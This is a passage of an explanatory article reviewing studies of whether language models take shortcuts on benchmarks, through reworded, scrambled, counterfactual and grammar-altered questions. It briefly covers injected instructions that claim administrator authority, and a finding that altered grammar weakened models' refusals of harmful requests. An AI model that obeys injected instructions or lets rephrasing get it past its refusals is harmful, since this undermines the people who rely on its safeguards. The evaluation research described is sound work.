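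The size of the drop depends heavily on which clauses the tester writes. Gemma 2 9B's score fell 57 points with Apple's irrelevant clauses and 30 points with those of Qu and Gomes, who also used a different prompt. Some of Apple's questions are arguably ambiguous. One question is how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The donation is not supposed to affect the answer, but the word "if" suggests that it does. Apple did not test people on these questions, so its study doesn't show how many would make the same mistake.

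### How much change can a model take?

Apple's test shows whether a change hurts a model's performance but not how much change the model can withstand. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, each with five levels: rewording, typing errors, layout, irrelevant sentences, extra background, conflicting instructions and changes that make the question unanswerable. For the first five, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, not on how much the generator was told to change. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a command that claims an administrator's authority. The five levels of unanswerable question are different types of problem rather than increasing amounts of change.

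A language model generated 5,673 candidates. Automatic checks tested whether each variant kept the necessary numbers and, for most kinds of change, whether it still entailed the original. Entailment was checked in only one direction, which suits added sentences but would let a rewording add information, so a language model also judged whether the meaning had survived. Unanswerable questions were checked separately to confirm that they had no answer. In total, 4,473 candidates passed, and the other 1,200 were rejected as doubtful.

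Golsefid summarizes the results with two measures. Stability is an accuracy score that gives more weight to questions with larger changes:

Stability = Σ(cᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ Σsᵢ

For each question i, cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and sᵢ is the size of the change. (Unanswerable questions can also earn partial credit.) The size is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unchanged questions:

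Collapse Point = lowest k for which accuracy(k) < 0.8 × accuracy(0)

Suppose an imaginary model gets 90% of the unchanged questions right and then answers ten questions at each level:

| Level | Size of each change | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The model's ordinary accuracy is 38 out of 50, or 76%. Its Stability is the sum of the weighted accuracies, 0.9 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 2.8 + 2.5 = 10.4, divided by the total weight of 15, which gives 0.69. This is lower than 0.76 because the model fails more often on the larger changes. The threshold for collapse is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, so the Collapse Point is level 4, where accuracy is 70%. One more right answer at that level would move the Collapse Point to level 5, so a Collapse Point based on few questions is not very reliable.

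Another weakness of stability is that it measures how many characters changed, not how misleading the change is. Adding "2 of the boxes are blue" to the pencil problem is a change of only 0.09, so it would count for much less than adding a long paragraph of harmless background.

Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. None of them was a leading model by late 2026. The table shows Stability, with any Collapse Point in brackets after it.

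| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
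| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable question | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording and every other change that didn't alter the problem or the instructions well. GPT-4o mini and Gemini had fairly similar accuracy on the unchanged questions, but only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when the question contained irrelevant sentences or extra background. This difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy score.

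All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though o4-mini and Gemini did so only at the highest level. This is less clearly a mistake, because the instructions were in the same message as the problem, and a model that follows them may be responding to what appears to be the user's request. The test is more relevant to products in which a model reads text from strangers, such as emails or web pages, and must not follow instructions in that text.

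The models also did badly on impossible premises, such as a version of the pencil problem in which Maya gives away 30 of her 24 pencils. o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o mini pointed out the impossibility only 7–8% of the time and otherwise tended to do the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary arithmetic, did best at 47%. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the models objected to 92–95% of questions with missing information under the same prompt. These questions are not strictly invariance tests, because the right response changes from a number to an objection.

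### Reversed and scrambled text

Harsher changes can make a question almost unreadable while preserving all its information. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some reversed the letters of each word or the order of the words. Others wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, mixed two problems together or replaced words with their opposites. A program could undo every transformation exactly, and the prompt explained the rule wherever the model needed it.

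GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Nemotron-7B's accuracy fell by 53% and Qwen3-30B's by 47%, even though both tried to answer.

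Golikov and colleagues argue that these open-weight models are too closely fitted to the usual format of problems. That would be a kind of shortcut, but the difficulty of decoding the text is at least as good an explanation. Language models read text in chunks that are often whole words, and reversing or separating the letters breaks up those chunks. A model must then recover the problem letter by letter before it can start the mathematics, and one slip can change a number. It may also run out of tokens, since the researchers counted any response that reached 32,000 tokens as a failure. On one grid transformation, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems.

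The pattern of results also favours the explanation that the models had trouble decoding the text. Even Gemini scored 99% on one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across the grid but 65% when it ran up and down, although only the difficulty of reading had changed. All the models did relatively well when the transformation replaced words but left the text readable. If they had been relying on familiar wording, they should have done badly there too.

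In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they were given a single problem. Long working can therefore hurt accuracy even when there is nothing to decode. A more direct check would be to have the model write out the decoded problem, score its decoding, and then give it the correctly decoded problem in a new conversation. If the model solves it there, its failure on the transformed problem came from decoding or long working, not from the mathematics.

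### What each kind of change can diagnose

A fall in accuracy becomes informative when the tester can separate the suspected cause from its main rival. This usually takes one extra comparison:

| Change | What a failure may reveal | Main rival explanation | Comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Reliance on familiar wording | Chance | Several sets of names |
| New numbers | Memory of the original answer | Harder arithmetic | The same calculations without the story |
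| Rewording | A shortcut based on particular words | The question's meaning changed | A human check of the variants that failed |
| Typing errors or layout | Dependence on exact spelling or format | Lost information, or software that misread the answer | A human attempt, and a look at the full responses |
| Misleading sentence | A habit of using every number | The sentence could reasonably matter | A neutral sentence with the same numbers |
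| Extra background | Difficulty picking out the relevant facts | The background altered the problem | The background in a shorter form |
| Conflicting instructions | Obedience to the wrong source | Obeying was reasonable | The same instructions inside a quoted document |
| Reversed or scrambled text | Dependence on the usual form of text | Decoding errors, refusals or length limits | A separate score for decoding |

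A model can pass this kind of test and still rely on surface patterns. Golsefid's irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini, but the checks that removed doubtful questions may also have removed the most misleading distractions. To find out whether a model would subtract the small kiwis, a tester has to include irrelevant details that seem to call for subtraction.

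## Does the answer change when the question does?

A model that recognizes a familiar question and repeats the usual answer can pass every invariance test, so testers also need sensitivity tests. Many of these use a *contrast pair*, which is an original question and a copy edited just enough to change the right answer, like the pencil problem with the gift reversed.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this older idea into a procedure for benchmark builders. The researchers made small edits to questions in ten existing datasets. One question pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the sentence false but keeps nearly all its wording, so a model that relies on the wording will still answer "true". They didn't check their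 edits against a model's answers while writing them, because that would have tailored the test to one model's quirks. For many of the datasets, one person could write about 1,000 edited questions in a week. Models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model answers every question correctly. Even without using any shortcut, a model that gets 90% of questions right and makes its mistakes at random would get every question in a set of four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Testers should therefore compare consistency with this baseline, not with ordinary accuracy. Failing a set shows that the model mishandles a relevant change, but passing is weaker evidence because nobody can write every edit that matters.

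### When the usual method stops working

In harder subjects, an edit can change both the answer and the method needed to reach it. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions. The students made two small edits to each problem, both of which changed the answer. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one.

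In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, ten are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat presents second in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

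Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three must sit together, but then ignored the order and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, Claude got it right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. A tester who asked only once could easily have concluded that the model had no problem with the question, or that it always made this mistake.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 18 models:

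| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. The simple edits are a useful control because they show that o1-mini could handle new numbers and new answers. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard edits also require more difficult mathematics, so the drop does not measure only reliance on familiar methods. To separate the causes, they read 20 wrong answers to hard edits where the model had solved the easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that most of the errors had other causes.

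A second experiment controls for difficulty by testing models on the same hard problems with and without a worked example, which consists of the original problem and its solution. With the example, the larger models solved many problems they had missed, but they also failed many they had solved without it. The new failures equalled 18–40% of each model's earlier errors and cancelled out most of the benefit. Difficulty cannot explain these failures because the hard problems did not change. Some may be chance, but the rest are good evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model that is otherwise able to solve the problem.

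### Making the changed question easier

Another way to deal with the objection is to make the edited question easier than the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, editing 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their numbers must start out equal or differ by a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour. The unpuzzle has 15 purple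 chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can pair off, leaving every chameleon on the island maroon.

OpenAI's o1 answered the unpuzzle correctly but still used the argument from the original puzzle. It concluded that an all-maroon island was possible because the arithmetic did not rule one out, and it did not describe the meetings that would produce one. Such an argument can show that an outcome is impossible, but not that it can happen. A tester who marked only the final answer would have missed this flaw in the reasoning.

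All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%, and o3, which scored highest on the easy versions, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human readers found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those 38, the answer was wrong and the solution was nearly the same as the original puzzle's.

It is still possible that the models found the easy logic difficult for some other reason. Malek and colleagues checked this by rewriting 64 unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, for instance, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. These are the percentages of right answers for five of the nine models in this comparison:

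| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, which is strong evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzle was part of the problem, though o3 improved by only about three questions. The scores in the table are also oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 18 of these 64 original puzzles, although it had missed only about 6 of the full 97, so the researchers must have used different answers or stricter marking. Comparisons between columns are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

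A similar benchmark, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), contains 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often giving remembered solutions that no longer fitted. Because people did better, it is less likely that the altered puzzles were too hard or badly written. Golsefid's impossible-premise questions also test whether a model reacts to a changed condition.

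### Changing the rules

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the rules for answering it. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. The 5 and 6 add up to eleven, which is one nine to carry and 2 left over. A model that has learned how carrying works should be able to adapt, but one that has mostly learned common sums may answer 41.

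The best-known study of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed rules, including two-digit addition in other bases, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the old ones.

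A model might fail such a test because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question about the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in tens. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did substantially worse on the main tasks, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its errors. If a model fails the check, the tester learns only that it did not understand the rule.

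The check does not show that the two tasks are equally hard. The researchers note that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and that base 11 needs an extra symbol. However, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Familiarity predicts this order, which difficulty alone would not. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

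Models that did well under the usual rules generally did well under the new ones too, so the study does not support dismissing ordinary scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

### Changing the facts

In most products, a model has to work with unfamiliar facts more often than with unfamiliar rules. In September 2026, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested how models handle unfamiliar facts in *MemoReason*, using the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and 12 questions about each. They turned every article into a template, like those in GSM-Symbolic, and generated ten fictitious versions of each with invented names, dates and numbers.

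In one fictitious article, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council is formed in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. A model cannot know the answer in advance, but the subtraction is no harder than with real events.

Paired templates keep the sentences, the question and the steps of the solution the same across versions. Each template has rules that keep the facts consistent. For example, if an article reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, any new numbers must also add up. Other rules preserve the order of events and keep numbers near their original size, which rules out a lifespan of 800 years. An AI model drafted the questions and templates, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Earlier studies had often compared factual and fictitious questions from different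 sources, so one set might have been harder.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, but overall accuracy fell by only 1.3–5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which raised its error rate by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Accuracy fell more, by 6.5–8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the changed facts. The largest reported drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question.

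More reasoning did not remove the gap. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a related model that reasons at length before answering, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 on fictitious ones, so it depended slightly more on familiar facts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a similar gap at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

If models were answering from memory instead of from the document, their wrong answers should often match the real-world fact. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0–3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Matches were just as rare when they kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers, which should have made recall more likely.

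The drop may therefore reflect the loss of useful background knowledge more than a misleading shortcut. A model that misreads a sentence in a real article may still answer correctly because it already knows the subject, but the same mistake in a fictitious article produces an error. Invented names may also be harder to keep track of, since a model often has to read an unfamiliar name in several pieces, and paired templates cannot control for that. Whatever the cause, a score on famous subjects will probably overstate how well a model handles a company's private documents.

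### Removing the right option

A tester can remove the option a model would usually choose from a multiple-choice question. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, the replaced option was "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them.

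All six models did worse on these 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 63 right answers to 57, and o3-mini dropped from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 right answers. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same.

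That argument overlooks a difference between the tasks. On the original question, a model can choose the most plausible option even if it is unsure. On the new one, it must be confident enough to reject every specific treatment or diagnosis offered. This is harder, and a doctor might also hesitate to do it in an exam, but the study did not test doctors. The results are good evidence that the models relied on having a plausible option to choose, but weaker evidence that they lacked the medical knowledge.

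The tester can replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers". The original answer remains correct, so any drop in accuracy shows the effect of the unusual wording. The tester can also ask the question without any options. If a model suggests reassurance unprompted but picks a drug when reassurance is missing from the list, it has the relevant medical knowledge, and its error comes from a habit of choosing something specific. A later paper, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, looks at this weakness more broadly and attributes failures in clinical problems to models' difficulty in adapting their reasoning.

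### Explaining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. Exams for people rely on this kind of inference, which works because human misunderstandings follow patterns. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define and write haiku incorrectly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the inference fails for a model that misunderstands concepts in ways people don't.

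For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

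- Classifying: deciding whether an example fits the concept. The models were wrong just over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 means chance.)
- Generating: writing a new example under given constraints. They failed 40% of the time.
- Editing: changing an example so that it fits the concept or no longer does. They also failed 40% of the time.

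People may also find it harder to use a concept than to define it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this objection with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they give no human scores for comparison. Their more useful finding for testers is that requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, only modestly improved its chances of getting the next ten right.

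Some of these failures have causes other than pattern matching. In a separate test, models wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged it in a new conversation. GPT-4o's two responses were inconsistent about 32% of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2%. A model that applied the same wrong rule both times would be consistent. GPT-4o's inconsistency therefore suggests that it handled the same concept differently when writing and when judging, which a tester would not discover by looking for a single shortcut.

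### Open-ended "what if" questions

Most of the models above are no longer among the strongest. WhatIfBench, published in August 2026, tests newer ones on imagined changes to the world, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Its 220 questions cover science, history and society (Wang, Du and colleagues, *The Illusion of What If*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55.

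The questions have no single right answer, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. Half of the score is the proportion of cause-and-effect links in the response that its own text properly supports. The other half rates how well the response covers a list of points written for that question, such as important mechanisms and physical limits. GPT-5.4 graded the responses, and its scores agreed fairly closely with people's (a correlation of 0.83).

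WhatIfBench measures a harder skill and does not isolate shortcuts. The most common fault in every model's weak responses was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect, which could just as easily occur in an explanation of real events. The fault closest to a shortcut is departing from the imagined premise, for instance by relying on how the world actually is. It appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 30–39% of the other models'. But the benchmark has no matching questions about real events, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from setting aside familiar facts. A paired version could add equally long explanations of real events, such as how the spread of smartphones changed daily life, and compare the two scores.

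## Does the model answer the grammar of a question instead of its meaning?

If questions about one subject often share a grammatical form, a model may learn to treat the form as a sign of the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is meaningless but has the same grammatical form as the first, an adverb followed by a verb, a name and another verb.

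The researchers call a sequence of parts of speech like this a *syntactic template*, and they call a subject area, such as geography, a *domain*. A template becomes a potential shortcut when it is much more common in one domain than in the data as a whole:

P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

If 30% of geography questions followed a certain template but only 2% of all questions did, the template would be a strong hint that a question was about geography. The hint would mislead a model when someone used the same template to ask about food in Paris.

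To separate grammar from meaning, the researchers write each prompt in five ways:

| Setting | Example | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Changed |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Destroyed |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

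The synonym and paraphrase settings are invariance tests, and the antonym setting is a sensitivity test. A model that still answers "France" in the antonym and disfluent settings may be relying on the template. The researchers run every setting twice, once with a template from the question's own domain (*in-domain*) and once with one from another domain (*cross-domain*). A model that has linked grammar to subject should do much worse cross-domain.

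### Teaching a model the shortcut

Shaib and colleagues first tested whether models can learn such a link. They took open OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained them further on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. The examples covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, each with its own sentence template. Sentences about countries followed the pattern "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". In the cross-domain test, the model had to complete a fact about a country in a sentence built on a different template, such as the one for artistic genres.

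These are the percentages of right answers for the versions of OLMo-2 that were already tuned to follow instructions, with the in-domain score before the arrow and the cross-domain score after it:

| Setting | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
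| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Within a domain, replacing words with synonyms or antonyms made almost no difference. Switching to another domain's template lowered scores by 37–54 points in the first three settings. Versions without instruction tuning behaved similarly. Larger models were no less vulnerable to the switch, although they did better on in-domain paraphrases. Because the researchers controlled which template went with which kind of fact, the results are good evidence that models can learn to link the two.

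These results are much weaker evidence that grammar alone can trigger an answer. The models scored only 13–24% on nonsense in the right template, slightly worse than on nonsense in the wrong one. These scores don't support Zewe's claim in MIT News that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. The models evidently needed recognizable words as well as a familiar template.

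The antonym scores are also hard to interpret, because only some of the antonym sentences reverse the original meaning. Some do so by saying, for example, that two things rarely connect. But one antonym version of the country sentence is "[place] is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with [country]". A place that lacks detachment from a country is connected to it, so the original answer still makes sense.

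The experiment shows that models pick up a grammatical cue when nothing else is available, but not that they prefer it to a clear meaning. The researchers deliberately made every sentence vague so that its words would not give away the domain. "Has a fundamental association with" could introduce a country, a capital or a river. Only the template indicated which kind of fact the researchers wanted, so a model had to use it to score well. When one model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England" instead of "London", the answer was marked wrong, though the sentence allowed either.

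### A test for existing models

Most testers cannot retrain a model, so Shaib and colleagues designed a procedure for models that already exist:

1. Collect prompt templates from data that the model probably trained on. Some training sets come with a fixed list of templates, and software can find common ones in other text.
2. Combine every test question with every template, and write synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions. With n questions and m templates, this gives n × m × 4 prompts in addition to the exact ones.
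3. Run the exact prompts. For each question, the templates that produced a right answer count as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. Then compare the model's scores on the other four versions between the two groups.

The researchers match the results to a set of profiles. Apart from a model that has simply not learned the task, they distinguish five:

| Behaviour | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
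|---|---|---|
| Correct | High where the meaning survives, low elsewhere | The same |
| Memorized facts | High in every setting | High in every setting |
| Memorized prompts | High only for exact prompts | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Word shortcut | High for exact and synonym, low for antonym and disfluent | Low in every setting |
| Grammar shortcut | High for exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

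The shortcuts in the last two rows both cause a cross-domain drop, so a drop on synonyms cannot show which one a model uses. Only high in-domain scores on antonyms and nonsense suggest that it relies on grammar.

The researchers tested four models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions built from fixed templates. The table shows results for Sentiment140, a task of labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Scores are percentages, again with in-domain first. The last column gives the smallest numbers of in-domain and cross-domain prompts that could produce the reported scores.

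| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase | Smallest possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 | 39 and 21 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 | 16 and 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 | 8 and 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 | 6 and 9 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that large, fully trained models rely on links between a question's grammar and its subject area. They also found that changing a prompt's grammar could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

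### Do the results fit the diagnosis?

OLMo-2-7B is the most informative of the four models because it is the only one the researchers could confirm was trained on these tasks. Its synonym score falls sharply, but its in-domain scores are only 46% for antonyms and 15% for nonsense. This pattern looks more like a word shortcut than a grammar shortcut.

The study's formal measure of reliance can hide this difference. For each domain, it adds the model's average success on prompts that keep the meaning to its average success on prompts that break it. With the synonym score as the first part and the mean of the antonym and disfluent scores as the second, OLMo-2-7B's total falls from 1.16 in-domain to 0.72 cross-domain. Synonym prompts account for 0.37 of that 0.44 drop, and these prompts cannot distinguish the two shortcuts.

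The appendix contains a better match. On a common-sense task, GPT-4o mini scored 78% with synonyms, 72% with antonyms and 78% with nonsense when the prompts were in-domain. When they were cross-domain, it scored 57%, 48% and 46%. Other results don't match any of the profiles. On e-SNLI, an entailment task, GPT-4o got 89% of in-domain prompts right when random words replaced the instruction but only 44% when synonyms did, a gap that a grammar shortcut would not produce.

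Small groups of prompts may explain some of these oddities. The paper does not report how many prompts each score represents, but Llama 4 Maverick's four in-domain scores are exactly what 2, 4, 5 and 3 right answers out of 6 would give. The real groups could be multiples of these sizes, but the same kind of pattern appears throughout the results. If GPT-4o's groups had 16 and 14 prompts, its synonym scores represent 11 and 5 right answers, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Chance is an unlikely explanation for OLMo-2-7B's drop because its groups are larger.

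The third step has a problem that larger groups would not solve. It sorts templates by whether the model got the exact prompt right, and a small change to a prompt usually doesn't change the result. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of all prompts and a 40% chance on the other half, for reasons unrelated to grammar or subject, and that synonyms don't change these chances. The prompts it happened to get right would then score about 75% with synonyms, and those it happened to get wrong would score about 47%. The procedure would show a 28-point cross-domain drop even though the model had learned no link between grammar and subject.

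Researchers disagree about how much models' answers depend on wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude marking. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC, the science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when software scored the likelihood of each answer option. When another language model judged whether the written answer was right, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Human markers also checked a sample of answers from six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

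This result is reassuring about ordinary benchmarks, but it does not remove the problem with the grammar test. Results for the remaining 27% of questions did change with the template, and the third step concentrates on such questions because it discards any that a model answers correctly with every template. Shaib and colleagues also marked the labelling tasks by searching each response for the correct label, so a response that expressed the right view in other words would have counted as wrong.

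A tester can avoid the sorting problem by assigning templates to domains from the training data, as the researchers did in their own training experiment. This requires access to the data, which are public for OLMo-2 but not for GPT-4o or Llama 4. Shaib and colleagues call their results for the latter two models speculative because they could not confirm that either was trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, so the study provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

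### When a nonsense question has a sensible answer

Grammar carries information about meaning, so even a high score on nonsense prompts would not prove that a model had made a mistake. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in ordinary texts with invented ones, keeping the word order and endings such as "-ing". Models could often work out what the text was about. Given a sports story published that day, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". It got the teams wrong but recognized that the story was about an American football player's contract. The story was too new for the model to have memorized it, so the structure, the numbers and the few remaining words must have been enough to identify the topic.

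A model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" without relying on the question's grammar. According to *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models process garbled text by filtering out noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words. The only useful word here is "Paris", which is easy to associate with "France". A tester could also ask "Clouded quickly Paris sit?", which has the same words in a different grammatical order. If the model answers "France" to both, the name probably prompted the answer. In a similar comparison in the training experiment, nonsense in the right template had no advantage.

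Labelling tasks need another control because, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes, models often favour particular labels whatever the input. A model that tends to say "positive" will label many positive tweets correctly even if the instruction is gibberish, so the tester should run the same gibberish with a blank in place of the tweet. The published antonym prompts also leave the tweet and the three labels in place. One asks "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a tweet whose author plans to make some art and play a video game. GPT-4o mini answered "positive", which ignores the "not", but it may have treated the odd wording as a mistake and answered the usual question.

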